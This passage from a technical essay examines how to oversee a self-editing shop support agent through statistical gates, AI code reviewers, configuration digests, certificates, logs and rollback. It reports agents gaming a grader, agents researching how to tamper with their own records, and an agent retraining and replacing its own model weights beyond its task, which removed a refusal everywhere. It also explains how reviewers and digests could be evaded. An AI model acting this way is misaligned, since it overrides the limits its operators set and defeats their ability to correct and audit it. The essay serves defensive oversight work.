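With 100 tests and a total allowance of 5%, reducing this margin to two points takes about 38,000 tasks per edit. Counting wins and losses takes far fewer tasks, because the two versions agree on most of them. If an edit fixes 3% of tasks and breaks 1%, about 2,800 fresh tasks give it an 80% chance of passing the hundredth test under the shared allowance.

The shop receives 1,000 requests a day, so even the smaller test uses nearly three days of requests. The shop could run about two such tests a week instead of ten, and only if someone worked out the correct answer to every request. Bundling five edits into each test would let it test ten edits a week again, but a harmful edit could then pass alongside four useful ones.

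Wu and colleagues describe a limited way to reuse test requests. The shop could keep a large fixed pool of past requests and, once each candidate is final, test it on a new random sample from the pool, allowing repeats. The statistics remain valid even if the same requests appear in several tests, but they guarantee improvement only on the pool. The agent may gradually adapt to the pool without getting better at new requests.

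### When the tasks change or the score is wrong

The cumulative guarantee also assumes a stable mix of tasks. If the mix changes, Cai and colleagues subtract the total shift from the guaranteed gain. For example, if the shop starts selling subscriptions and these grow from nothing to 3% of requests, the deduction is three points, which is more than the guaranteed gain from four edits like the one in the table. This deduction assumes the worst case, in which the agent handled every displaced request correctly and fails every subscription request.

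The agent itself may cause the shift. If it becomes more generous, customers may learn to ask for more refunds, and the requests it was tested on will no longer be typical. Cai and colleagues have a correction for this, but to use it in deciding on an edit, the shop would need to know before release how large the effect could be.

The score also has to be accurate. In another HarnessX run, an edit raised accuracy on research questions from 74.8% to 79.6% and passed the gate. Transcripts examined in the next round showed that most of the newly solved tasks were genuine improvements, but part of the gain wasn't real because the agent had passed some tasks by exploiting regularities in the answer format that the grader accepted. HarnessX later restricted the new tool to questions where a second source could confirm the answer.

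Cai and colleagues allow for an imperfect score by subtracting twice its largest possible error from the guaranteed gain. Their condition covers every possible answer to every task, so it is nearly useless for pass-or-fail grading. If the grader can pass even one completely wrong answer, the largest error is 1 and the guarantee disappears. Wei and colleagues need only a limit on the average error for each version they compare. That is more realistic, but the shop would have to check a sample of grades by hand, and repeat this whenever an edit might have changed how the agent satisfies the grader.

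### A rising average can hide rare disasters

Even with stable tasks and accurate grading, these rules protect only average performance. Suppose an edit prevents ten ordinary mistakes a day, such as quoting the wrong delivery date, but sends one more refund a day to the wrong person. Total failures fall from 50 a day to 41, and the pass rate rises from 95% to 95.9%. With enough test data, a gate based on the pass rate should accept this edit, and it would count as progress under the cumulative guarantee. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

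The Two-Gate rule's limit on side effects doesn't help much here. A limit of 0.01 on the average change across working tasks would allow a group that makes up 1% of them, perhaps refunds on gift cards, to go from always right to always wrong. Cai and colleagues suggest limiting the average change among the worst-affected tasks instead. A limit on the worst 1% would protect every group at least that large, but measuring it can take on the order of 100 times as much data.

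The shop could also give severe failures more weight in the score. If a wrong refund counts as 500 ordinary mistakes, the edit above clearly makes things worse. But the result then depends almost entirely on rare events, which a test of ordinary size will usually miss. Even if the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a wrong refund, it could still make one a day in use, and the shop would need a fresh set of that size for every edit. For failures this rare and costly, a spending limit that the payment service enforces, outside the code the agent can edit, protects the shop more dependably than another statistical test.

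## Review of the agent's code changes by a trusted model

Some harmful edits pass every test but are visible to anyone who reads the code. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, for example, a reader who knew the setting would have seen the problem with the disabled website check at once. A trusted reviewer is a separate model that reads each edit before it takes effect and is relied on not to work against the operator.

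Developers already use AI to review AI-written code in ordinary software projects. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. At least 248,641 (8.8%) received an AI review. In 84% of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the change.

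### From proposed edit to decision

Suppose the shop's support agent proposes an edit that lets customers have a refund sent to a different card. The new code looks up the order number and pays the refund, but it doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer who is asking. All the protected cases pass, because the test customers only ask about their own orders. A review of this edit would go as follows:

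1. The agent submits the changed lines, the failure that prompted them and the effect it expects.
2. The admission gate runs the candidate and adds the test results.
3. The reviewer reads the edit together with the rest of the agent's code, and can run parts of it in a sandbox.
4. The reviewer accepts the edit, returns it to the agent with a reason, or passes it to a person.

The reviewer has to notice what is missing from the edit. The best clue may be elsewhere in the code, such as in the function that cancels orders, which does compare the order with the customer's account.

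In *HarnessX*, the agent submits its edit with a structured form that lists the changed files, the evidence that the mechanism works, the tasks the edit should fix or might break, and a sign that must appear in the logs if the new code runs. The system can then compare the next round's logs with the prediction. But the form contains only the agent's own account of its edit. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend that a reviewer treat everything the author controls as unverified, including comments, documentation and tests. For example, a reviewer should not rely on a comment that ownership has already been checked until they find the check in the code.

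### Grounds for trusting a reviewer

An operator can't directly confirm that a reviewing model isn't working against it, but the operator can remove some of the things that push the model toward approving changes.

Models can be worse at judging code they have just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and other actions, either in a new conversation or straight after producing them. In the coding test, the probability that a working patch would get a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. In another setting, models that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code base were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when they rated it as their own earlier work.

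Neither telling a model that it had written the patch nor having it reason more made much difference. The bias came mainly from the patch's position in the conversation, so reviewing the patch in a new conversation removes most of the bias, even with the same model. Tests on ready-made patches can hide the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that had biased GPT-5, the figure stayed at 0.99. The shop should therefore test its reviewer on edits its own agent wrote, in the arrangement it will use.

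A model may not be much better at finding errors in its own work when it reviews that work in a new conversation instead of the original one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, the same model scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

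Knowing the score can also bias a reviewer, since a rise in the pass rate is an easy reason to approve. *ModularRSI* (2026), which edits scaffolds module by module, leaves the scores out of its review prompt. The reviewer must find a concrete causal link between the change and a recorded failure, and reject changes that suit only the tasks at hand. But the component that made the edit also reviews it, so the reviewer isn't independent.

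The reviewer, like the rest of the admission gate, has to run outside the code that the agent can edit. It doesn't need permission to change that code. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the editing agent can write only to the scaffold's workspace. The logs, the program that checks results and the model settings are read-only, so the agent can't raise its score by disabling the check or switching to a stronger model.

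*BOXBOX* (2026) describes a system without this separation. Its review sessions examine past work and revise the scaffold, but they run on that scaffold, so each revision can affect later reviews. If the shop's reviewer worked this way, an edit that shortened long files to save money could hide part of every later edit from the reviewer.

### A weaker reviewer or one with the same blind spots

These precautions don't make a reviewer competent. An operator might choose an older, less capable model because it has a longer record of good behaviour, but that model may not understand the agent's edits. A reviewer as capable as the agent is often the same model or a similar one, and may overlook the same mistakes.

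*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming problems to measure how model capability affects code review. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it and returned a final version without running any code. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
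| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The stronger model helped the weaker one a great deal, but the weaker model did harm as a reviewer, fixing three of Claude's failed programs and breaking 13 working ones. In the examples the researchers read, the weaker model tended to discard a sound design and start again. A reviewer that can only accept, return or escalate an edit can't break a working program by rewriting it, though it would probably have rejected some of the 13. The experiment covers one pair of models on self-contained puzzles, so it provides little evidence about reviewing changes to a large code base.

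Song's planted errors give some evidence on blind spots. Two reviews by the author's own model, each in a new conversation, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 on the 29 items with complete data. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the author's own model. The program that matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors may have miscounted some, but the mixed pair clearly missed many, 65 of the 150 by its count.

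*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family often worked better than self-checking, and that the benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a reviewer from another company will provide less and less independence.

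A weaker reviewer can do better when it has something definite to check. It may not be able to tell from the code whether the refund edit is safe, but it can ask the candidate to refund another customer's order and see whether the refund goes through. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents' records of their work, and has weak reviewers rely on evidence they can check mechanically. It also warns that a test written by the agent may miss the same problems the agent missed. The agent that left out the ownership check would probably not write a test for it, so the reviewer or the shop has to supply that test.

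### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer is the most heavily used one with published results. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained it as part of its Codex coding models. By October 2025, the reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside OpenAI.

Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how the change interacts with everything else. GPT-5, given the whole repository and the ability to run code, caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. In the refund edit, the function would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only the changed lines, but a reviewer with the repository could compare it with the function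 that cancels orders.

The team also had to trade precision against recall. Recall is the share of real problems that a reviewer flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It aims for comments with a high value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{human verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

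where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose a flag costs the shop $50 of someone's time to check, and a false one costs another $20 in delay. If the suspected flaw would cost $5,000, the flag is worth raising when it has more than a 1.4% chance of being correct. If the flaw would cost $60, the chance has to be above 87.5%. A reviewer should therefore flag a possible flaw in the refund code on slight evidence, and a clumsy greeting only when it is nearly certain.

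A reviewer for a self-editing agent should probably favour recall more than OpenAI's product does. The shop can make the review compulsory, so the main harm from a false alarm is a delayed or lost improvement. Trębacz and colleagues similarly keep the automated checks they use while training models, which are deliberately over-sensitive, separate from the reviewer that developers see.

The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change. For code written by people, 53% of comments do. The team takes the small gap as a sign that review remains effective on model-written code. These percentages show that authors often find the comments useful, but they don't measure accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments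 on her own code, then finding after an hour's work that the reviewer had been right. The percentages also don't count the problems the reviewer missed.

A separate test measured recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of them even with a small computing budget, but it consistently found a smaller share in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and this share fell faster for Codex's code as the budget shrank. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so a tendency to miss the same kinds of problems could explain the difference, but the problems in Codex's code may also have been harder to find. Recall on all problems is probably lower than this test suggests, since the test contains only problems that a similar reviewer had already caught.

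### Edits stopped for the wrong reason

A reviewer can reject a harmful edit without finding what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 89 harmful and 50 harmless pull requests to measure how often this happens. For each harmful request, they wrote down in advance which flaw the reviewer should name and what evidence would establish it.

They ran the widely used commercial reviewer CodeRabbit on 31 of the harmful pull requests. It blocked 24 but named the real flaw in only 16. In 14 of the 31, the flaw was a missing check or other safeguard, as in the refund edit. CodeRabbit blocked nine of these and named the flaw in three. It named the flaw in 16 of the 24 pull requests where the evidence was in the changed files, and in none of the seven where the evidence was elsewhere in the repository.

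In one case, an automation product let a user resume a saved run by supplying its identifier. The code that loaded the run didn't check which project it belonged to, so a user could open another project's saved conversations. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how a secret appeared in the user's browser. Fixing that problem would have left the more serious flaw in place.

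The size of this gap depends heavily on the choice of cases. Twelve of the 31 were flaws that the researchers' own reviewer, PRGuard, had found in real projects, and these accounted for six of CodeRabbit's eight wrong explanations. CodeRabbit did much better on the other 19 cases, blocking 14 and naming the flaw in 12.

PRGuard describes what the change does, collects related code, proposes a specific flaw, and then checks each step of its explanation against the repository in a separate call to the model. Running on DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 22 of the 31 and named the flaw in 22. It blocked four of the 50 harmless pull requests (five with GPT-5.5). CodeRabbit blocked none of the six harmless ones it reviewed.

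Access to the repository doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will look in the right place. In a small trial, a Codex agent could search the whole repository, but the flaws in three of the changes were visible only by comparing the new code with similar code elsewhere. The agent reviewed each of these changes twice and blocked the change in four of the six reviews, but never named the flaw. The flaw in the refund edit is also visible only through such a comparison, so OpenAI's finding that repository access helps in general may not apply to it.

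A wrong explanation is a particular problem when the author is an agent that revises and resubmits automatically, because the agent will fix whatever the reviewer named and leave the real flaw in place. The second review may reach a different verdict. When researchers repeated PRGuard's reviews, the verdict changed in up to a quarter of cases. Suppose the reviewer has an 80% chance of blocking the refund edit each time, always for the wrong reason, and each review is independent. The chance that it accepts the edit within four submissions is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. The shop can reduce this risk by sending an edit to a person after its second rejection.

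### A reviewer for leaked answers and bloated prompts

A reviewer with a narrower task may be easier to design well. *HarnessEvolve*, a system from Huawei, improves an agent's scaffold using practice tasks with known answers. The model that writes the edits could raise the practice score by copying those answers into the agent's instructions, which would not help on new tasks.

To prevent this, Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, added a separate gate agent that reads every edited file. The gate scores each file from 0 to 1 for how far the edit embeds failed questions and their answers, and rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8. It also rejects an edit that adds more than five worked examples to a file, since long lists of examples bloat the prompt and tend to suit only the practice tasks. A rejected edit goes back with a written reason, and the system drops it if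 it still fails after three revisions. Edits that pass move on to performance tests.

The original agent correctly answered 43.4% of test questions about telecom networks. The full system reached 86.9%, and a version without the leak and bloat review reached 80.1%. The review seems to have added almost seven points, but this comparison covers only one model and one set of questions. It also doesn't measure how often the gate agent misjudged edits.

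Checking an edit for leaked answers is easier than security review because the reviewer has the leaked material and can compare it with the edit. A text search would find answers copied word for word, so the model is needed only for disguised copies. In the shop, the reviewer could catch an edit that made the agent pass one protected case by naming its order number and the correct refund. But it would approve the refund edit with the missing ownership check, because that edit contains no leaked answers or extra examples.

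### What the error rates mean for 1,000 edits

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 edits, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer stops 80% of the harmful edits and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | about 50 | 58 |
| Accepted | 2 | about 940 | 942 |

About 0.2% of accepted edits are harmful, compared with 1% of proposed edits. If a person checks everything the reviewer stops, they read 58 edits instead of 1,000, but about six in seven are false alarms. At the same rates, the shop, which has 520 edits a year, would have about 30 edits to check and would accept one harmful edit each year.

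These rates are in line with the benchmark, though perhaps slightly optimistic. CodeRabbit blocked 77% of the harmful pull requests it reviewed, and PRGuard wrongly blocked 8% to 10% of the harmless ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the reviewer would stop 99 harmless edits instead of 50. More careful instructions may not reduce these false alarms, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that elaborate prompts can make models more likely to criticize correct code.

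Wrong explanations could also let some of the eight caught edits through. CodeRabbit named the wrong flaw in a third of its correct blocks. At that rate, a person would be given a misleading reason for two or three of the eight. If that person checked the stated problem, found it harmless and approved the edit each time, the number of harmful edits that took effect would rise from two to nearly five.

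Adding a second reviewer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two reviewers with the same error rates and independent mistakes would together miss 0.4 harmful edits on average and wrongly stop about 97 harmless ones. If both missed the same harmful edits, they would still miss two. Song's results suggest that real pairs of models fall between these two cases.

The calculation also assumes that each harmful change is made in a single edit. Reviewers miss more of these changes when they are spread over many edits that each look harmless.

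### Whether people still need to read the edits

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should stop requiring people to review routine code changes. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly correct style and ask about intent, and rarely catch deep errors. AI agents make this worse because their code usually looks correct and arrives faster than people can read it. The queue grows, and reviewers approve changes because the tests pass, which gives the company little protection. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review most changes, and that people review high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

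Monperrus also discusses several objections. A model may approve a change it doesn't understand, where a person would admit to being unsure. The author and reviewer may share blind spots. A change can contain text that manipulates the reviewing model, a risk that human reviewers don't face. His main remedies are to require agreement between several different models, to train reviewers to say when they don't know, and to use specialized models for security.

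His criticism of human review is persuasive, but the evidence that agents can replace it is weaker. He relies heavily on benchmarks that test whether agents can fix bugs, which is a different skill from finding the flaw in someone else's change. He also describes agent reviews as deterministic, but PRGuard's verdicts often changed when the same model reviewed the same code twice. Song's best pair of reviewers missed more than 40% of the planted errors, and Song concludes that model reviewers should supplement human review, not replace it.

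OpenAI's experience partly supports both positions. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer prevents real errors. They also call over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz says some developers have begun to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. If this habit spreads, adding a model reviewer could weaken human review even at a company that still requires it.

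The argument about volume applies less to the shop than to a software company. If each edit takes 20 minutes to read, ten edits a week take a little over three hours, which is reasonable for a system that pays out money. The shop could also have a person read only the edits that affect payments or customer records. The refund edit would go to a person under Monperrus's proposal too, because it is a high-risk change, so the disagreement is about routine edits.

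For routine edits, the shop could let the reviewer decide and have a person read a random sample of the edits it accepts. This would do little to find rare harmful edits. In the example of 1,000 edits, a person who read 100 of the 942 accepted ones would have only a 20% chance of seeing at least one of the two harmful ones.

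## Tying test results to an exact version

A test suite's or reviewer's approval of an edit applies to one version of the agent, so the shop can rely on it only if that version is the one answering customers. Version pinning means fixing the exact model, code, tools and settings that may run. An operator can confirm that the pinned version is running by checking its configuration digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any part it covers changes.

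### What belongs in a version

A pinned version needs to include the model, every scaffold part Ren and colleagues list, and the agent's runtime settings and permissions.

| Part | What to record | A change that old results don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint of the weights, or the provider's exact version name | The provider points a general name at a newer model |
| Decoding settings | Randomness, length limits, reasoning level | The shop lowers the reasoning level to save money |
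| Prompts | Full text of instructions and skill files | The line about who may receive a refund disappears |
| Code | Control code and the libraries it uses | A library update rounds amounts differently |
| Tools | Version and code of each tool | The payment service starts reporting cents |
| Permissions | Allowed actions, accounts and spending limits | The refund limit rises from $100 to $1,000 |
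| Persistent memory | Stored rules, and the rules for saving and retrieving | The agent saves a new policy about angry customers |

Settings are easy to leave out of a version record because people often don't think of them as part of the program. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, the model lost most of its score in the standard scaffold when it was switched to the low reasoning setting. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a smaller case at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent on trial was checking new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule for converting names to plain Latin letters dropped the accents.

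A test result covers only what the agent was allowed to do during the test. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that ties one agent version to its test evidence within a stated "operational envelope", which includes the permitted actions, the subject areas, the rules that apply and the level of autonomy. Each higher level of autonomy requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. If a person approved every refund during testing, the certificate would not cover the same code issuing refunds without approval.

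### From a set of files to one digest

A digest comes from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins `d7a8fbb3`, and adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes that to `ef537f25`. No publicly known method can produce two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

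The shop could use it as follows:

1. It writes a manifest, which is a list with an entry for each part in the table.
2. It hashes each file and puts the result in that file's entry. A refund limit or a reasoning level goes in as a plain value.
3. It puts the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that the same configuration always produces the same text.
4. It hashes that text to get the configuration digest.
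5. After testing, the assessor signs a statement that joins the digest to the results.
6. Whenever the agent starts, a separate program recomputes the digest from the files it is about to load. It starts the agent only if the digest matches a signed one.

Correcting a spelling mistake in a greeting changes the digest as completely as deleting the refund limit does. The digest therefore doesn't show whether a change requires new tests, but the shop can compare the two manifests to see which part changed.

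If the shop rents its model, it has no weights to hash, so the model's entry is only a name. The digest then stays the same even if the provider changes the model behind that name.

### A certificate that fails when the tools change

Ordinary digital certificates prove who an agent is but remain valid when its abilities change. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write code and run unit tests, which then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials still work, although nobody approved an agent that can browse the web.

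Zhou's remedy, from March 2026, is a capability-bound certificate. It extends the standard format that websites use to prove their identity, and adds the model's provider and version, limits on what the agent may delegate and access, and a digest of the agent's skills. Here a skill is a tool the agent can call. If skill $i$ has identifier $s_i$, version $v_i$, code fingerprint $h_i$ and permissions $P_i$, the digest is

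$$H=\text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}\{(s_i,v_i,h_i,P_i)\}\big).$$

When the agent asks for a protected credential, such as the key to the payment service, a verifier checks that the certificate traces back through valid signatures to a trusted issuer, that the digest of the agent's current skills matches the one in the certificate, that the agent's trust level is high enough for that credential, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If the support agent has given itself a tool for issuing store credit, the digests differ and the agent loses access to the payment key until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

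In its basic form, the whole check takes about 97 microseconds. Waiting for authorisation takes much longer. If a manager takes an hour to respond, about 40 requests arrive while the agent can't pay refunds. The shop can avoid this gap by keeping the old version running until the candidate is certified.

The check works well against a tool whose code has changed under the same name and version, provided the verifier can hash the code. For closed-source tools, Zhou instead hashes the public description (name, version and interface), so a payment service that switched from dollars to cents without updating its description would pass.

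The certificate also names the model, but the access check compares only the skills, so Zhou relies on other methods to detect a substituted model. In a variant that hides an agent's tools from outsiders, the agent computes the digest itself, and an agent able to edit the code that does this could keep presenting its old skills.

### Leaving memory out

Zhou excludes memories and preferences from the digest. Tool definitions determine which actions are possible, and they rarely change. The agent's choice among those actions depends partly on conversation history and memory, which change with every interaction. If saving an address invalidated the certificate, the shop's agent could lose access hundreds of times a day.

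Excluding memory is practical, but it leaves out some of the changes that did the most damage in experiments. The saved strategies that weakened a coding agent's refusals in the work of Shao and colleagues were part of its memory, as were the records that led a service agent to favour refunds. Both agents would have kept valid certificates under Zhou's scheme because their tools had not changed.

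Zhou proposes to cover memory and conversation by recording interactions and replaying some of them. Replaying an interaction can show that the declared model produced the recorded answer from the recorded input. But if that input included a saved rule to refund anyone who mentions a lawyer, the model would issue the refund, and the replay would confirm that the record was genuine.

A compromise is to divide memory by what each part can express. The shop could keep customer records in fixed fields, such as address, order number and preferred language, and leave their contents out of the digest. General instructions on how to treat customers would go in a separate file that the digest covers. This fails if the records include a free-text notes field that the model reads, since the agent can write a policy there too.

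### Proving which code ran

A digest identifies one version, and a change log records how each version replaced the last. In a hash-chained log, like the one in Akhtyamov's credit-screening study, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one. If $e_k$ is the text of entry $k$ and $\|$ means joining two strings, then

$$f_k=\text{SHA-256}(f_{k-1}\,\|\,e_k).$$

Changing the entry for one edit changes its fingerprint and therefore every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute them all or delete the latest entries, so the shop should regularly give a copy of the newest fingerprint to someone else. The log also has to be out of the agent's reach. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, around one in five of the OpenAI test agents involved in a July 2026 attack on another company researched how to tamper with their own records.

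If the shop also stamps each request with the current digest, it can establish months later which version issued a particular refund. It may still be unable to make that version repeat what it did. A hosted model can behave differently under an identical scaffold because the provider has changed the model, the decoding settings have drifted, a tool has returned different data, or the stored material that the agent searches has changed. Akhtyamov at first treated identifying a version and reproducing its behavior as one property, and separated them after a referee objected.

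Suppose the agent refunds an order in March because the delivery company's website lists the parcel as lost, and the parcel turns up in April. The same code and model would now refuse the refund, and an investigator who reran the case without the March tracking page would wrongly conclude that the agent had made a mistake.

Akhtyamov recommends pinning the model version and decoding settings, recording tool responses, and regularly sending the model a fixed set of prompts to detect a silent change. Zhou gives a formula for how much such prompts can establish. If a model passes $n$ replayed prompts, drawn independently from the kind of requests it really gets, then with 99% confidence it would fail the same comparison on at most a fraction

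$$\epsilon = 1-0.01^{1/n}$$

of requests. Fifty prompts give a limit of about 9%, and 500 give 0.9%, which for the shop is still nine requests a day.

Some models' answers also vary too much between runs to compare in this way. Zhou reran nine models and scored how closely the characters in their answers matched, from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Answers from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so for a model like Kimi K2.5 the score barely distinguishes a rerun of the same model from a substitute. Zhou's pass mark for prose is only 0.10, which many substitutes could clear. Zhou then combines the score with three other measures of similarity, which makes the comparison stricter.

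Special hardware can attest to which model ran, with no replay needed, but most services that rent out models don't offer it. A company that hosts its own model can simply hash the weights as it loads them.

### The agent that replaced its own model

Hosting the model brings a different risk, because the agent may be able to access the weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes a test in which this happened. Two copies of one model loaded from the same file of weights. One ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had made up. The application got every kelp query in its held-out test wrong.

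The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries and that it should make sure the application handled them. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen and adds that the prompt gave the agent full access to the command line. The prompt didn't mention training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it could also access the weights and training tools and deploy a new model. It decided that the model was the problem, retrained it and deployed the new version. The application then ran on the retrained model, and every later copy of the agent would too.

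The setting was constructed, so the result shows that such a replacement can happen but is little evidence of how often it would. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the code. Capable models proposed retraining even without any hint in the task or code, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole replacement.

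Irregular also looked for side effects. It planted six made-up values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them (an access key, an email address and a home address) without the original source. In another run, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application refused too much. The agent needed training examples that the model would have refused to write, so it wrote a short program to generate them. Training on those examples removed the refusal, as the prompt had arguably asked, but also removed it from every other service that used the model.

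Neither a digest of prompts, code and tools nor Zhou's skills digest would have changed when the weights were replaced. Recording the model's name wouldn't help either if the agent saved the new weights under the old name. The digest has to include a hash of the weights.

Where the check ran would also matter, because an agent with full access to the command line could update the list of approved digests while installing the new model. It could do this without intending to deceive, since ordinary deployment scripts often regenerate such lists. The program that loads the model should therefore run under an account that the agent can't use, and accept only digests signed with a key that the agent can't access.

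Removing a model's training tools doesn't guarantee that its weights will stay the same. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, with training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way. In a related experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. No one would notice so small a change by looking at the file, but comparing its hash with the original's would reveal it.

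### Going back to an earlier version

Akhtyamov lists easy reversal as one advantage of changing only the scaffold, since an operator can restore the previous version. The shop can keep all 520 versions from a year because each is a small set of text files. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an operator short of space may overwrite the original and be unable to restore it.

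Suppose an edit goes live on Monday morning, and on Thursday morning the shop finds that it has caused the agent to approve refunds on used goods. Since Monday, the agent has handled about 3,000 requests and made four more edits, all tested on top of the faulty one. Restoring Sunday's version would discard those four edits. Removing only the faulty edit would keep them, but it would create a new version, with a new digest, that nobody has tested.

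Memory is harder to restore. If the agent spent three days saving notes such as "used goods qualify", Sunday's code will read them and may go on approving the refunds. Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory would remove the notes, but it would also remove three days of customers' new addresses. The shop can avoid this choice if it labels each stored item with the digest of the version that wrote it. It can then pull out the notes from the faulty version, check them, and keep the addresses. Labels can't restore older entries that the faulty version overwrote, so the shop also needs to save the earlier values.

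The old code can also be unable to read user data correctly. If the edit had started storing prices in cents, the old version would read a $40 order as $4,000. Storing data in both the old and new formats until the edit is known to work would prevent this, but it would require some extra code.

The shop can use the log to list the refunds it has already paid and decide which to pursue. Customers who were told that used goods qualify may hold the shop to that promise even if they haven't been paid yet.

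### Three policies and their costs

The shop can forbid live edits, collect them for a pinned release, or let each one take effect with its own digest. The table assumes ten edits a week under the third policy and a test of 3,000 tasks for every version. If no wrong refunds occur in the test, that is enough tasks to put an upper bound of about one a day on them.

| | No live edits, yearly release | Pinned release every four weeks | Continuous edits |
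|---|---|---|---|
| Versions a year | 1 | 13 | 520 |
| Requests per version | 365,000 | 28,000 | 700 |
| Test runs a year | 3,000 | 39,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Average wait for a fix | 6 months | 2 weeks | Only the testing time |

Forbidding live edits requires the least testing, but it is the worst policy for customers with a known problem. At the released agent's rate of 50 failures a day, the shop would have about 18,000 failures a year, including many it already knew how to fix.

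With pinned releases, the agent still proposes edits, but they go into a separate copy. Edits wait two weeks on average, so if one would prevent a failure a day, 14 failures happen during the delay. Testing 40 edits together also makes a bad result harder to trace. If a single edit is at fault, the shop can find it by repeatedly halving the batch, which takes up to six more rounds of tests.

Continuous editing delivers fixes soonest, and calculating the digests takes little computation, but gathering evidence to attach to each digest takes far more work. Few operators could carry out 1.5 million test runs a year, so most versions would get a much smaller test. Live use wouldn't provide enough evidence either. Even if the shop checked all 700 requests that a version handled and found no wrong refunds, the true rate could still be 0.43%, or four a day, and by then another version would be in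 use.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to make continuous editing accountable. The base model stays frozen, and only a versioned scaffold and a small adapter that steers the model can change. Every accepted change comes with a certificate that an auditor can check, issued against a fixed error budget for the whole series of changes. This ties evidence to each version, but because the budget is fixed, later edits may need much stronger evidence to pass, as described earlier.

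Freezing the weights limits the agent under any of these policies. Akhtyamov points out that the agent can then learn only what instructions and code can express, and that tasks beyond the base model's abilities still require engineers.

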